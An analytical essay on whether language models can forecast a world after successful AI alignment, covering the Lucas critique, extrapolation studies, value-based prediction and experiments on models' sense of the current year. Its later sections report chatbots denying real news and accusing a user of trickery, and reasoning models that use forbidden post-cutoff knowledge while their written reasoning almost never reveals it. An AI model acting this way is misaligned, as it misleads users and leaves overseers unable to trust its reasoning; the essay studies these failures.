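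In the 1970s economists used large statistical models both to forecast the next few quarters and to estimate the effects of untried policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that accurate forecasts were no evidence that the policy estimates were right. The models' equations summarised decisions that people and firms had based partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations and therefore the equations. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

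One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more only when prices rise more than they expected.

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, and each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. Output is then 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation. An economist who fits a line to these records would forecast that permanent 6% inflation will keep output 2% above trend. But once sellers expect 6% inflation, output returns to trend.

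The policy can also change the slope of the line. If the general price level becomes more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less. In Lucas's model the response is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of price differences between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances start out equal, this fraction is 1/2, and a new policy that triples σ² lowers it to 1/4.

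Lucas pointed out that forecasters kept their short-term forecasts good by regularly refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors, even as the underlying relationships drifted. AI developers do something similar when they train new models on newer text. A model can therefore predict next month's events well without having learned anything about how people would behave under very different conditions.

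Lucas thought economists could still try to make such forecasts by using past changes of policy to estimate how behaviour varies with policy. He thought this had some hope of working when the government announced a new rule and people understood it, but not when the government made a series of unexplained decisions.

A language model has an advantage here over the economic equations of the 1970s. Its training text covers hyperinflation, rationing, revolutions, and people who stopped working because they had retired or inherited money. It may have learned how behaviour depends on circumstances, which is what Lucas wanted economists to estimate. But the people who stopped working lived in societies where most other adults still worked, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to a society where hardly anyone needs to work.

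### Learning a mechanism

Some learners predict cases unlike any they have seen because they have found a mechanism that still operates in those cases. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes small neural networks that fail to do this because they can only produce straight segments joined at corners. Trained on y = x² between −3 and 3, such a network fits the curve closely with many short segments. Beyond 3 it continues its last segment, roughly the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36, and the error grows without limit as x increases.

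The same type of network can learn y = |x|, two straight lines that meet in a corner at zero, and then predict it almost perfectly at any distance from the training data. To do so, it must be able to represent the function, and its data must include the corner. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven. If successful alignment would be an abrupt change of this kind in history, a model trained only on what came before is in a similar position, even if it is flexible enough to represent what comes after.

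Rocha and colleagues go further and claim that a model generalises beyond its data only when what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This is stricter than forecasting requires, since a forecast of 2050 would be valuable if it got a few large features roughly right, even without an exact model of society.

Another of their experiments shows that distance from the data is a poor guide to which questions a learner can answer. They used a wave pattern whose spacing changes with distance from its centre. Someone who had recovered the exact rule could show that the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test questions. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those questions, and methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the data rated these questions the most uncertain. But finding the rule requires the right assumptions,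 and the researchers knew it because they had made the pattern.

Accurate predictions alone do not show whether a model has learned the mechanism behind the data. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but the forces it output followed a nonsensical law that changed with the set of solar systems it was applied to.

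Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the learner's built-in assumptions. The original model treated nearby positions as unrelated symbols. When they gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training examples, it learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Both versions can predict a planet's path, but only the force law also covers a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, because that comet's path is not an ellipse.

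Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent whose decisions stay close to the best possible under a large set of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. A causal model represents what would happen if something were changed, as well as what usually occurs together. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that coping with new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new tasks in familiar ones. These results describe what a successful agent must have learned, but they don't show that training on text will produce such an agent.

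### What predicting all text would require

Some alignment researchers think that a powerful enough learner, trained on enough text, would learn a model of the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a good model of the writing is indirectly a model of dogs. Training text also includes laboratory results, server logs and tables of measurements. A perfect predictor of all this would have to model whatever produced it, and so would contain more knowledge than any single author has. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize, more cautiously, that good text predictors contain a model of the world.

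The argument concerns a limit that no real training run reaches. It also assumes that the text is enough to identify the world, which its defenders acknowledge may be false. The text could fit many worlds besides ours, because people leave much of what they know unwritten and can't write down facts that nobody knows. For forecasting, these worlds also include ones that match ours until the training cutoff and then diverge. Even a perfect model of everything written so far would have to spread its probability across them.

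Training also puts very little pressure on a model to be right about rare situations. Suppose one token in ten billion depends on understanding some unusual kind of society, and a model's surprisal on each such token is 10 bits higher than it needs to be. This raises its average surprisal by only a billionth of a bit per token, which is too small to notice. If no text directly records a kind of society, the training score includes no penalty for predicting it badly. A model could then predict that society only by using something it learned for other reasons. For example, a model that learns how prices work in many recorded societies might apply this to an unrecorded one.

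### What networks do far from their data

When inputs are unlike the training data, a neural network's outputs can drift towards a constant instead of continuing a trend. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. The outputs tended to move towards a constant that was often close to the best answer possible without using the input. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, with all ten equally common, that answer is a 10% probability for each digit.

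A likely cause, according to the researchers, was that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers of a network, so the fixed numbers that each layer adds dominated the output. There were exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. The researchers assumed that the correct answer for a given input stayed the same, so their study did not cover changes like the new pneumonia drug.

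Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with their own results. Networks with few inputs and no limit on their output tend to continue in a straight line, whereas many larger networks can settle on a constant because they contain steps that keep the numbers within bounds. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an obviously absurd one.

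If language models behaved like this, they would describe an unfamiliar future as an average of everything people have written. More recent work suggests the pattern does not carry over so simply. Lei and Cooper asked models for the values of a curve without giving them any points. The answers often followed a trend, such as a straight line or a steady rise, and some trends continued for inputs in the thousands, although the main tests ran only from −5 to 5. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that a language model learns a different distribution for each context, including rare patterns. It attributes bland output mostly to developers' choices, such as always picking the most probable token or training an assistant to use generic phrasing.

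Kang and colleagues' explanation gives another reason to doubt that a model would retreat to an average when asked about the world after alignment. In their account, a network does this when the input itself differs from its training data. A question about 2050 uses ordinary words and grammar, and thousands of novels and essays already contain similar sentences. The world it describes is unfamiliar, but the network processes only the words. It may therefore answer as fluently and confidently as it would about last year. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested forecasts of social change.

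### Mathematical proofs and forecasts

Language models can produce correct results that nobody had written before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the company's model Claude, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

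Earlier in the year, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Results like this are evidence against Rocha and colleagues' view that language models learn only the appearance of logic.

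If the Riemann hypothesis can be proved from the axioms in today's textbooks, the hard part is working out the proof, and the rules of deduction will not change in the meantime. Forecasting is different because much of what will happen by 2050 does not follow from anything written today, however well a model reasons.

A checker also makes it possible to use a model that is usually wrong. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being correct, 5,000 attempts will produce about five correct proofs, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The checker rejects the rest. *Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes results that go beyond past human practice to combinations of models with search, reinforcement and evaluation. A set of 5,000 descriptions of 2050 may also include a few good ones, but nothing can pick them out before 2050. Training on forecasts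 that have already come due rewards skill at questions with short deadlines.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This result may not last, since Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat the test. Forecasts of a distant future are harder to check than those papers, which reviewers can read and judge now.

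We can still check some parts of a forecast today. A model can calculate how much energy a proposed city would need if every resident had ten household robots. An engineer can verify that calculation, because the physics will not change, but can't verify that people would want ten robots each.

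## Whether an aligned future can be predicted from what people value

If alignment succeeds, very capable AI systems will steer the world towards what people want. Human writing, from prayers to product reviews, is full of evidence about what people want. A model trained on that writing might therefore predict where an aligned world ends up, even if it cannot predict how the world gets there. This is probably the best argument that a text predictor could forecast such a world.

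### Ends without means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains in *Belief in Intelligence* how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't guess which way the car will turn at any junction, but can be confident that it will reach the airport. To be confident of this, the visitor doesn't need to know where the drive began, but must believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

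Yudkowsky's other example is a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player guessing either one's next move would pick whatever looks best to a weak player, so the guesses would be the same for both. The belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only the prediction of who wins.

The Elo system in chess quantifies that prediction without using any information about moves. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point gap gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. An 800-point gap gives 0.99.

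The article *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, an observer gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore gives the same probabilities for both players' moves, but expects Deep Blue to do far better over the whole game. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has a merit the observer missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer can give the same probabilities for their moves and still expect different results only because nobody can calculate every line of play.

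A language model that writes the history of an aligned world one event at a time resembles RandomBlue because it draws each step from its own uncertainty about what a far more capable system would do. Like any detailed description, the whole history is unlikely to be right even if each step probably is. The model may do better if someone asks directly about the end state.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were unimpressed. One pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole, although nobody can predict its bounces. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result unless one also knows that he is trying to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which lets us predict a room's temperature but not when the heating will come on. This reader said we are confident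 in Kasparov because of his record of beating strong players. Superhuman aligned systems have no such record, so the argument has to assume their ability and their goals. It covers only what the world would be like if alignment succeeded, not how likely success is.

### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more pessimistic about predicting the future. Early in his career, he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell told him that no one could write that story. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

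Campbell's objection applies mainly to predicting a superhuman character's individual moves, because writing that character's scenes requires thoughts that the author can't have. *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the broader claim that people can know nothing about minds cleverer than their own. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, without knowing what the machine was for.

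Vinge wasn't consistent about the broader claim either. In the same essay, he predicts faster technical progress and mass unemployment from automation. He also imagines a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities, who could grant every safe wish. He writes that this would create "a new universe we never really understood", filled with benevolent gods. People could predict that their wishes would come true in that world, but almost everything else would be beyond their understanding.

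### How much the goal settles

Even in chess, the goal determines very little of what happens. If we ignore draws, naming the winner takes at most one bit, but recording one player's forty moves, each chosen from about thirty legal ones, takes nearly 200 bits.

The predictable features of an aligned world are those that almost every human aim requires. Being murdered or starved would defeat almost anyone's plans, so a world steered by what people in general want should contain little violent death or involuntary poverty, and much less untreated disease. By the same reasoning as for the alien machine, energy would probably be plentiful, because it helps with almost any purpose.

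If successful alignment means that AI systems do what people want, the prediction that people will get what they want is true by definition. The forecast is informative only where it specifies what they want, and a model's training text is most useful for that part.

The same reasoning doesn't determine whether nations still exist, what technology people use, how they spend their days or how many of them there are. Digital minds, meaning software with experiences or interests of its own, would widen the range of possible futures. If such minds are possible and easy to copy, the population could be a few billion or many trillions, depending on whether people want the copies and count them. Present-day writing contains no settled view on this, since almost nobody has had to form one.

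*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) compares reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an island, which is easier if the island is large. But the larger the island, the less a forecaster can infer about where the ship will land from knowing that it will arrive. Suppose there are a million equally likely worlds. Knowing that the outcome will satisfy people rules out 99.9% of them if 1,000 would satisfy people, but only 90% if 100,000 would.

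A defender can reply by forecasting only what all the satisfactory worlds have in common. That forecast may include what matters most to someone deciding whether to fear the future, but it falls far short of describing the world.

### Whose values

Chess also has an agreed definition of winning and fixed limits on what can happen. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine every move a strong program might make, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody has written down equivalent rules for the world, and people don't agree on what would count as winning.

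An AI system might reliably do what one government wants while that government impoverishes everyone else. Its developers could say they had aligned it, yet the forecast of little involuntary poverty would be wrong. The best reply is that who is in charge may matter less than it seems. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future under the right conditions. Without such agreement, people who care most about the good could still bargain with people who want other things.

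The group asks whether the future will be good, which is a different question from whether anyone can predict it. Convergence would help a text predictor only if the predictor could work out from existing writing what people would converge on.

Predicting an aligned future from what people value is difficult if their values change as they reflect. Writers in 1700 left plenty of evidence about what they valued, but few would have asked for votes for women. A system that gave people what they would want after a century of thought might build something that most people today would oppose. But writing also records how people changed their minds and which arguments persuaded them. A model could extend those changes, especially where the arguments are already in print, as they are for better treatment of farm animals. This works less well when a change depends on experiences nobody has had, such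 as growing up among digital minds.

Reflection might also go wrong or stop early. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists false ideas that spread well and early decisions that restrict later generations as possible causes. AI systems could influence what people want, deliberately or not. Wants recorded before those systems existed would then be a poor guide to the wants the systems end up satisfying.

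### Rivals and limits

In Yudkowsky's example, nobody is trying to stop his friend from reaching the airport. Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of ½, however strong they are. Two governments with equally capable AI systems and opposed aims would be in the same position, and knowing both aims would not help anyone predict which one prevails. They may even end up with something neither wanted, such as heavy spending on weapons that each keeps up because the other does, although both would rather spend the money on something else. Vinge thought that this kind of competition would defeat any law against building superhuman machines. Forethought likewise lists evolutionary dynamics, rather than anyone's deliberate choices, among the things that might shape the future.

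The defender answers that both sides can gain in most human dealings, unlike in chess. Very capable systems should be good at finding agreements that everyone prefers to a fight, so it is reasonable to predict few ruinous wars among aligned systems, provided each side can trust the other to keep its word. The terms of the agreements would depend on bargaining power, which can't be inferred from what people value.

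Even capable people can't always get what they want. The friend can't drive to the airport over a collapsed bridge, and a chess player can't escape checkmate, however high their rating. Some wishes are incompatible, as when two households want the last house on the beach. A parliament may reject a plan that would benefit most voters. A defender can say that limits often make forecasting easier, because they rule things out, and that physical limits will be the same in 2050. Political limits are less dependable, because past parliaments are a guide to them only if the future has parliaments, and we can't tell that from the goal alone.

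### Utopias on paper

A model asked to describe an aligned world can also draw on existing descriptions of good futures. Holden Karnofsky looked for these and reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that the main anthology was nearly all fiction and that recent writers preferred dystopias. Described utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because one picture can't show many ways of life, and alien because so much that readers care about is missing. In *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community, people work four hours a day and spend the rest as they like, but Karnofsky could only picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. The more successful examples, such as *Star Trek*, set most of their action where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one.

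Karnofsky also tested descriptions of utopias on several hundred people, and no description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The best-scoring one let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others, and made everyone rich enough to afford it. A version centred on government scored very badly, although most respondents leaned left.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a rare book-length attempt outside fiction to imagine such a future. Bostrom assumes that technology has solved humanity's practical problems and asks what would then give life meaning. Machines could do the paid work and remove the need for much of the effort in shopping, exercise, study and even parenting. He looks for value in pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake and purposes they set themselves. The book is philosophy and takes this world as given, so it offers a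 model good questions but hardly any evidence about which answers people would choose.

Text about the future is biased for reasons unrelated to what is likely. Novelists need conflict, so the share of written futures that go badly mostly reflects what makes a good story. Readers' distaste for a described future is also poor evidence that it won't happen. Karnofsky notes that a description of today's world could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago. An accurate account of 2050 might repel today's readers in the same way, and training that rewards replies people like would tend to remove the repellent parts.

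A defender of the argument from values would say that the model should ignore utopian writing, because ordinary documents are better evidence. In them, people complain about their commute, move country for a job or sit up with a sick child. Karnofsky's survey fits this view, since it suggests that people want room to choose. But the winning description mentions "daily activities that they enjoy" without naming any. Karnofsky regards this as a dilemma for anyone describing a utopia, because freedom in general is hard to picture and any particular way of life puts many people off.

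### Futures written by language models

*ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025) collected 108 descriptions of possible, probable and preferable futures from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The great majority were very hopeful, while surveys of young adults in the United States and Finland had found them pessimistic about the world's future. The word "religion" appeared in only three descriptions, although forecasters generally expect large religious populations to persist. Lantta notes that professional futurists also tend to leave religion out.

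The models' probable futures differed from their preferable ones. Ideas such as telepathy and space colonies appeared in 67% of the probable futures and 50% of the preferable ones, while a spiritual regard for nature appeared in 14% and 61%. If the argument from values is right, successful alignment should bring the two kinds of future closer together. Lantta's prompts didn't mention alignment, so they didn't test whether a model would predict this.

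*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports a similar positive bias in group conversations simulated by language models, which are idealised and free of conflict. A model with this bias would describe a pleasant 2050 whether or not it based the prediction on anyone's values.

Models may also change the technology in a scene but leave the society much the same. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked OpenAI's image generator for Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures added drones and holographic tablets but hardly changed the social and political setting, even though protesters across the country had recently opposed compulsory hijab and said publicly what future they wanted. Little political change by 2040 might still be a fair guess, and the researchers don't claim to know why the system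 produced these images.

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, somebody in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving tradition and organising a community event. The prompts didn't ask about the future, and larger models may do better. Still, a model that repeats the same plot across so many countries might also repeat it in stories about the future.

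*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 stories per model in English and German with human fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. The human authors built their settings mainly through what characters did, whereas the models relied more on atmosphere and feeling. Some of that difference may come from the age of the books. But a description of 2050 that is mostly atmosphere would leave out what people do all day, which the argument from values can't provide either.

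Lantta found the three models' pictures of 2050 fundamentally similar, but their agreement may be little better evidence than one model's picture, because models trained on much the same text can easily share a mistake. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that commercial models gave more similar answers than people did on three standard creativity tests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises an earlier study for calling models' outputs homogeneous without measuring how similar people's answers would be, but the Duke comparison did include people.

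These futures seem to come less from the literary tradition than from the optimistic style of consultants' reports and helpful assistants. None of the studies tested whether a model can reason from values to outcomes. A researcher could test this by telling a model that alignment had succeeded and varying whose wishes the AI systems served. A model that reasons from values should describe a very different world when the systems answer to one ruling family than when they answer to everybody.

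## Whether a model asked about the future predicts it or writes as someone of today

What a model has learned about people's values, or anything else, helps with questions about 2050 only if the model answers them with a forecast, rather than with what a present-day author would write in a text dated 2050. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in January 2023 that models at the time mostly wrote like present-day authors.

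Training gives a model practice at telling real documents from invented ones only for dates before its cutoff. Pages headed "2015" include news reports from 2015 and stories written in 1990 and set in 2015, and the two read differently. For "2050", the training data has only invented pages.

### Where the camera stops

The camera in Hubinger and colleagues' comparison stands for every step between the world and the training file. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, one program copies part of it, another filters the copies, and a third splits what remains into tokens. A good predictor has to model both the world and these steps, because the steps determine which documents can appear in the training file.

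The model must estimate when the collection of its text stopped. If it has learned that collection ended at a fixed date before 2050, then a page dated 2050 must be invented. The page could be real if the model has learned that collection might still be going on.

The chance a model gives to the copying running until 2050 strongly affects whether it should treat a page headed "2050" as real. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 100,000 is an invention dated 2050, and that if the copying ran until 2050, one document in 50 would be a real page from that year. A model that gives a 1% chance to the copying running that long should think a page headed "2050" is 95% likely to be real. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, that falls to 17%, and at 1 in a million to 0.2%. Training hardly distinguishes between these three models, because pages headed "2050" are so rare. It slightly favours treating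 them as inventions, since all such pages in the training data are invented.

Hubinger and colleagues saw some reason for a model to expect text written later than its training data. That data already comes from many different dates, and developers often train a model on text up to, say, 2021 and then train it further on text from 2022.

The end date is also blurred in practice. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of dated events, found several partial cutoffs within a single model, because different phases of training had added different knowledge. Developers' announced cutoffs were sometimes wrong by months or years.

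### Early tests on GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues ran a few informal tests. When they told GPT-3.5 to write a text from a future date, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. They also asked text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model of that period, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 although it had accepted the same words with an earlier date.

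The model's judgments were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterms dated to years without midterm elections, and a report of snow in New York dated July. Since the model does not reliably use such clues to the date, its judgments about 2050 are weak evidence of anything.

In one example from an earlier version of their paper, they gave the heading about solving alignment a future date instead of a research group's name. They removed the example after these tests because they were no longer convinced that the date had a real effect. They came to believe only weakly that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, and thought that direct evidence would require good tools for examining a model's internals.

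### The year a model writes from

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used such tools in a neater test. They gave base models the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and recorded the probability of each verb that could follow. "Was" and "were" imply that the year is over, while "is", "are" and "will" imply that it is not. The model's implied current year was the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" were together more probable than "was" and "were".

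Across 13 base models, the year at which the model switched from past to future tense was within 0.85 years of its training cutoff on average, so models learn from ordinary text where the past ends. In one of them, OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the network's internal activity that encoded whether a year was past or future. When they replaced its value with the value for a different year, the verb usually changed tense to match. Values taken from four-digit numbers that weren't years often worked too. The model therefore seems to be recalling a fact about the numeral more than tracking time, and the researchers compare the mechanism to factual recall.

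Base models were much less consistent when asked directly what year it was. The smaller OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years depending on how the question was worded. After training on sample dialogues, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers shifted all the years in those dialogues by a fixed amount, the answer shifted by the same amount.

They then tried to move a model to another year. They told a version of OLMo2-1B, in its standing instructions, that the current year was one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and never implied a year outside 2019–2030. In a separate attempt, they gave the model no such instruction but trained it on dialogues with shifted years. Some of the results were:

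| Target year | Year stated after instruction | Year implied by tense after instruction | Year implied by tense after training on shifted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | 2022 |

OLMo2-1B is very small by current standards. The researchers also instructed nine newer models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, matched its tenses to the target year 53% of the time. None of the others reached 40%, although two of them stated the right year every time.

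Tense is a narrow measure, because a model told it is 2058 could write "in 2041 there will be" and still describe 2058 well. But the experiment shows that an instruction can change the date a model states without changing the date it writes from, which fits GPT-3.5's use of "today".

### Asking a model to forget

The effect of a date in a prompt is easier to check when the date is in the past, because people know what happened next. Researchers have often told models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain year, hoping to test the models' foresight on past events.

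Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, prompted three models to answer using only information from before a stated date. When asked directly about something that had changed since that date, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They switched only 19.2% of the time when the question was about something a later event had caused, rather than about the event itself. For example, with a cutoff of 2018, the correct answer for the year of the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, as planned, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

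A future date might have the same lopsided effect. A model told that AI systems do nearly all the work in 2050 could repeat the fact when asked, yet still write about commuting, job interviews and pensions as if nothing had changed. None of these studies tested this, but it would resemble what the image generator did when it added drones to an Iranian school without changing the society around it.

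Some models did better. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, switched on about 71% of the questions about consequences, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. Better prompts can help too. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o restate its supposed cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date before answering. On a filtered set of the same questions, this raised its rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up events from after the cutoff. It isn't clear why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other, but a model trained to reason may handle the restriction differently from an ordinary model told to think step by step.

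Models' probability forecasts also draw on knowledge they were told not to use. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the sets, and only 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics.

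To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better), although the two were about equally good on questions whose answers neither could have known. Models trained to reason had a larger gap between the two sets than other models did (0.097 against 0.067). Yet 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention anything after the stated date, so reading it would not have revealed the leak.

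To measure a model's foresight from 2015, researchers therefore need a model that never saw text written after that year. Having a current model pretend that it is 2015 does not work, because it has already seen the later text.

### Real news that looks invented

If models learn that text from after their cutoff is invented, real news from after the cutoff should look invented too, and sometimes it does. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT answered a question about the raid with "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web So Why Don't They*. It also attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Wired magazine, which ran the test on free versions of the chatbots,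 attributed ChatGPT's answer to training cutoffs. Perplexity, an AI search service, also got the answer wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection in November 2025, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Access to search did not fully solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post by a regular user, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3.0 Pro described search results about the American government as "alternate reality or satire". When the model was asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning included the possibility that the user wanted a forecast presented as current news. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable. One commenter suspected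 that the model's doubts about the date were a side effect of training it to resist manipulation. If so, they come more from post-training than from the text used in pretraining.

These anecdotes may not be typical, since people share the funny ones. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 and 49% of claims from 2025 or later. But some of the claims were false, so part of the drop could come from GPT-4o believing things that never happened.

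Chatbots do that as well. In a trial that began in February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and in many of them a chatbot had accepted a fake. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models all took an AI-generated picture of the Earth for a photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. The models may make both kinds of error because their answers depend largely on how plausible a claim was beforehand. People expect a Moon mission to photograph the Earth, but few expected American troops to seize a president.

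ChatGPT would have been right to give that particular raid a low probability the month before, because most events of that sort never happen. But it was wrong to deny the raid after it had happened, when it could have searched or answered "I don't know."

But the errors from dismissing surprising events add up when forecasting a distant future. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance of happening by 2050, a forecaster is right to call each one unlikely, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen. A model that rejects every such event as satire will describe a 2050 without surprises, which is itself improbable. The world after successful alignment would presumably be far stranger to a present-day model than the news of January 2026 was, and the model might classify an accurate account of it as obvious fiction.

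### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues thought developers could probably train models to predict the future even if the models don't do so by default. One of their proposals is to train on text in the order people wrote it. The model would then always be predicting text written later than what it had already seen, so a question about next week would be the same kind of task as its training.

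The paper raises the concern that if the text runs continuously, each step into the future is minutes or hours long, and the model may learn nothing about longer steps. Developers could leave gaps in the text, but the model would then have few examples to learn from, because thirty years of web text contain only three separate ten-year gaps. The paper still expresses hope that people could extend a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead to predict much further.

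Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested the effect of training data order on a small scale. They wrote 1,000 short biographical records for each of 25,000 invented people, with each record beginning with a year from 2000 to 2024. A person's birthday stayed the same across records, while their employer changed fairly often. They trained one model on each person's records in chronological order and another on the same records shuffled.

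The model trained on the records in chronological order was accurate about the latest period but lost what it had learned about earlier ones. It also made little use of the year printed at the start of every record. Successive records of the same person nearly always agreed, so repeating the last answer worked almost as well as using the year. In the shuffled records, the same person appeared with different employers in quick succession, so the model trained on them had to use the year to predict the right employer.

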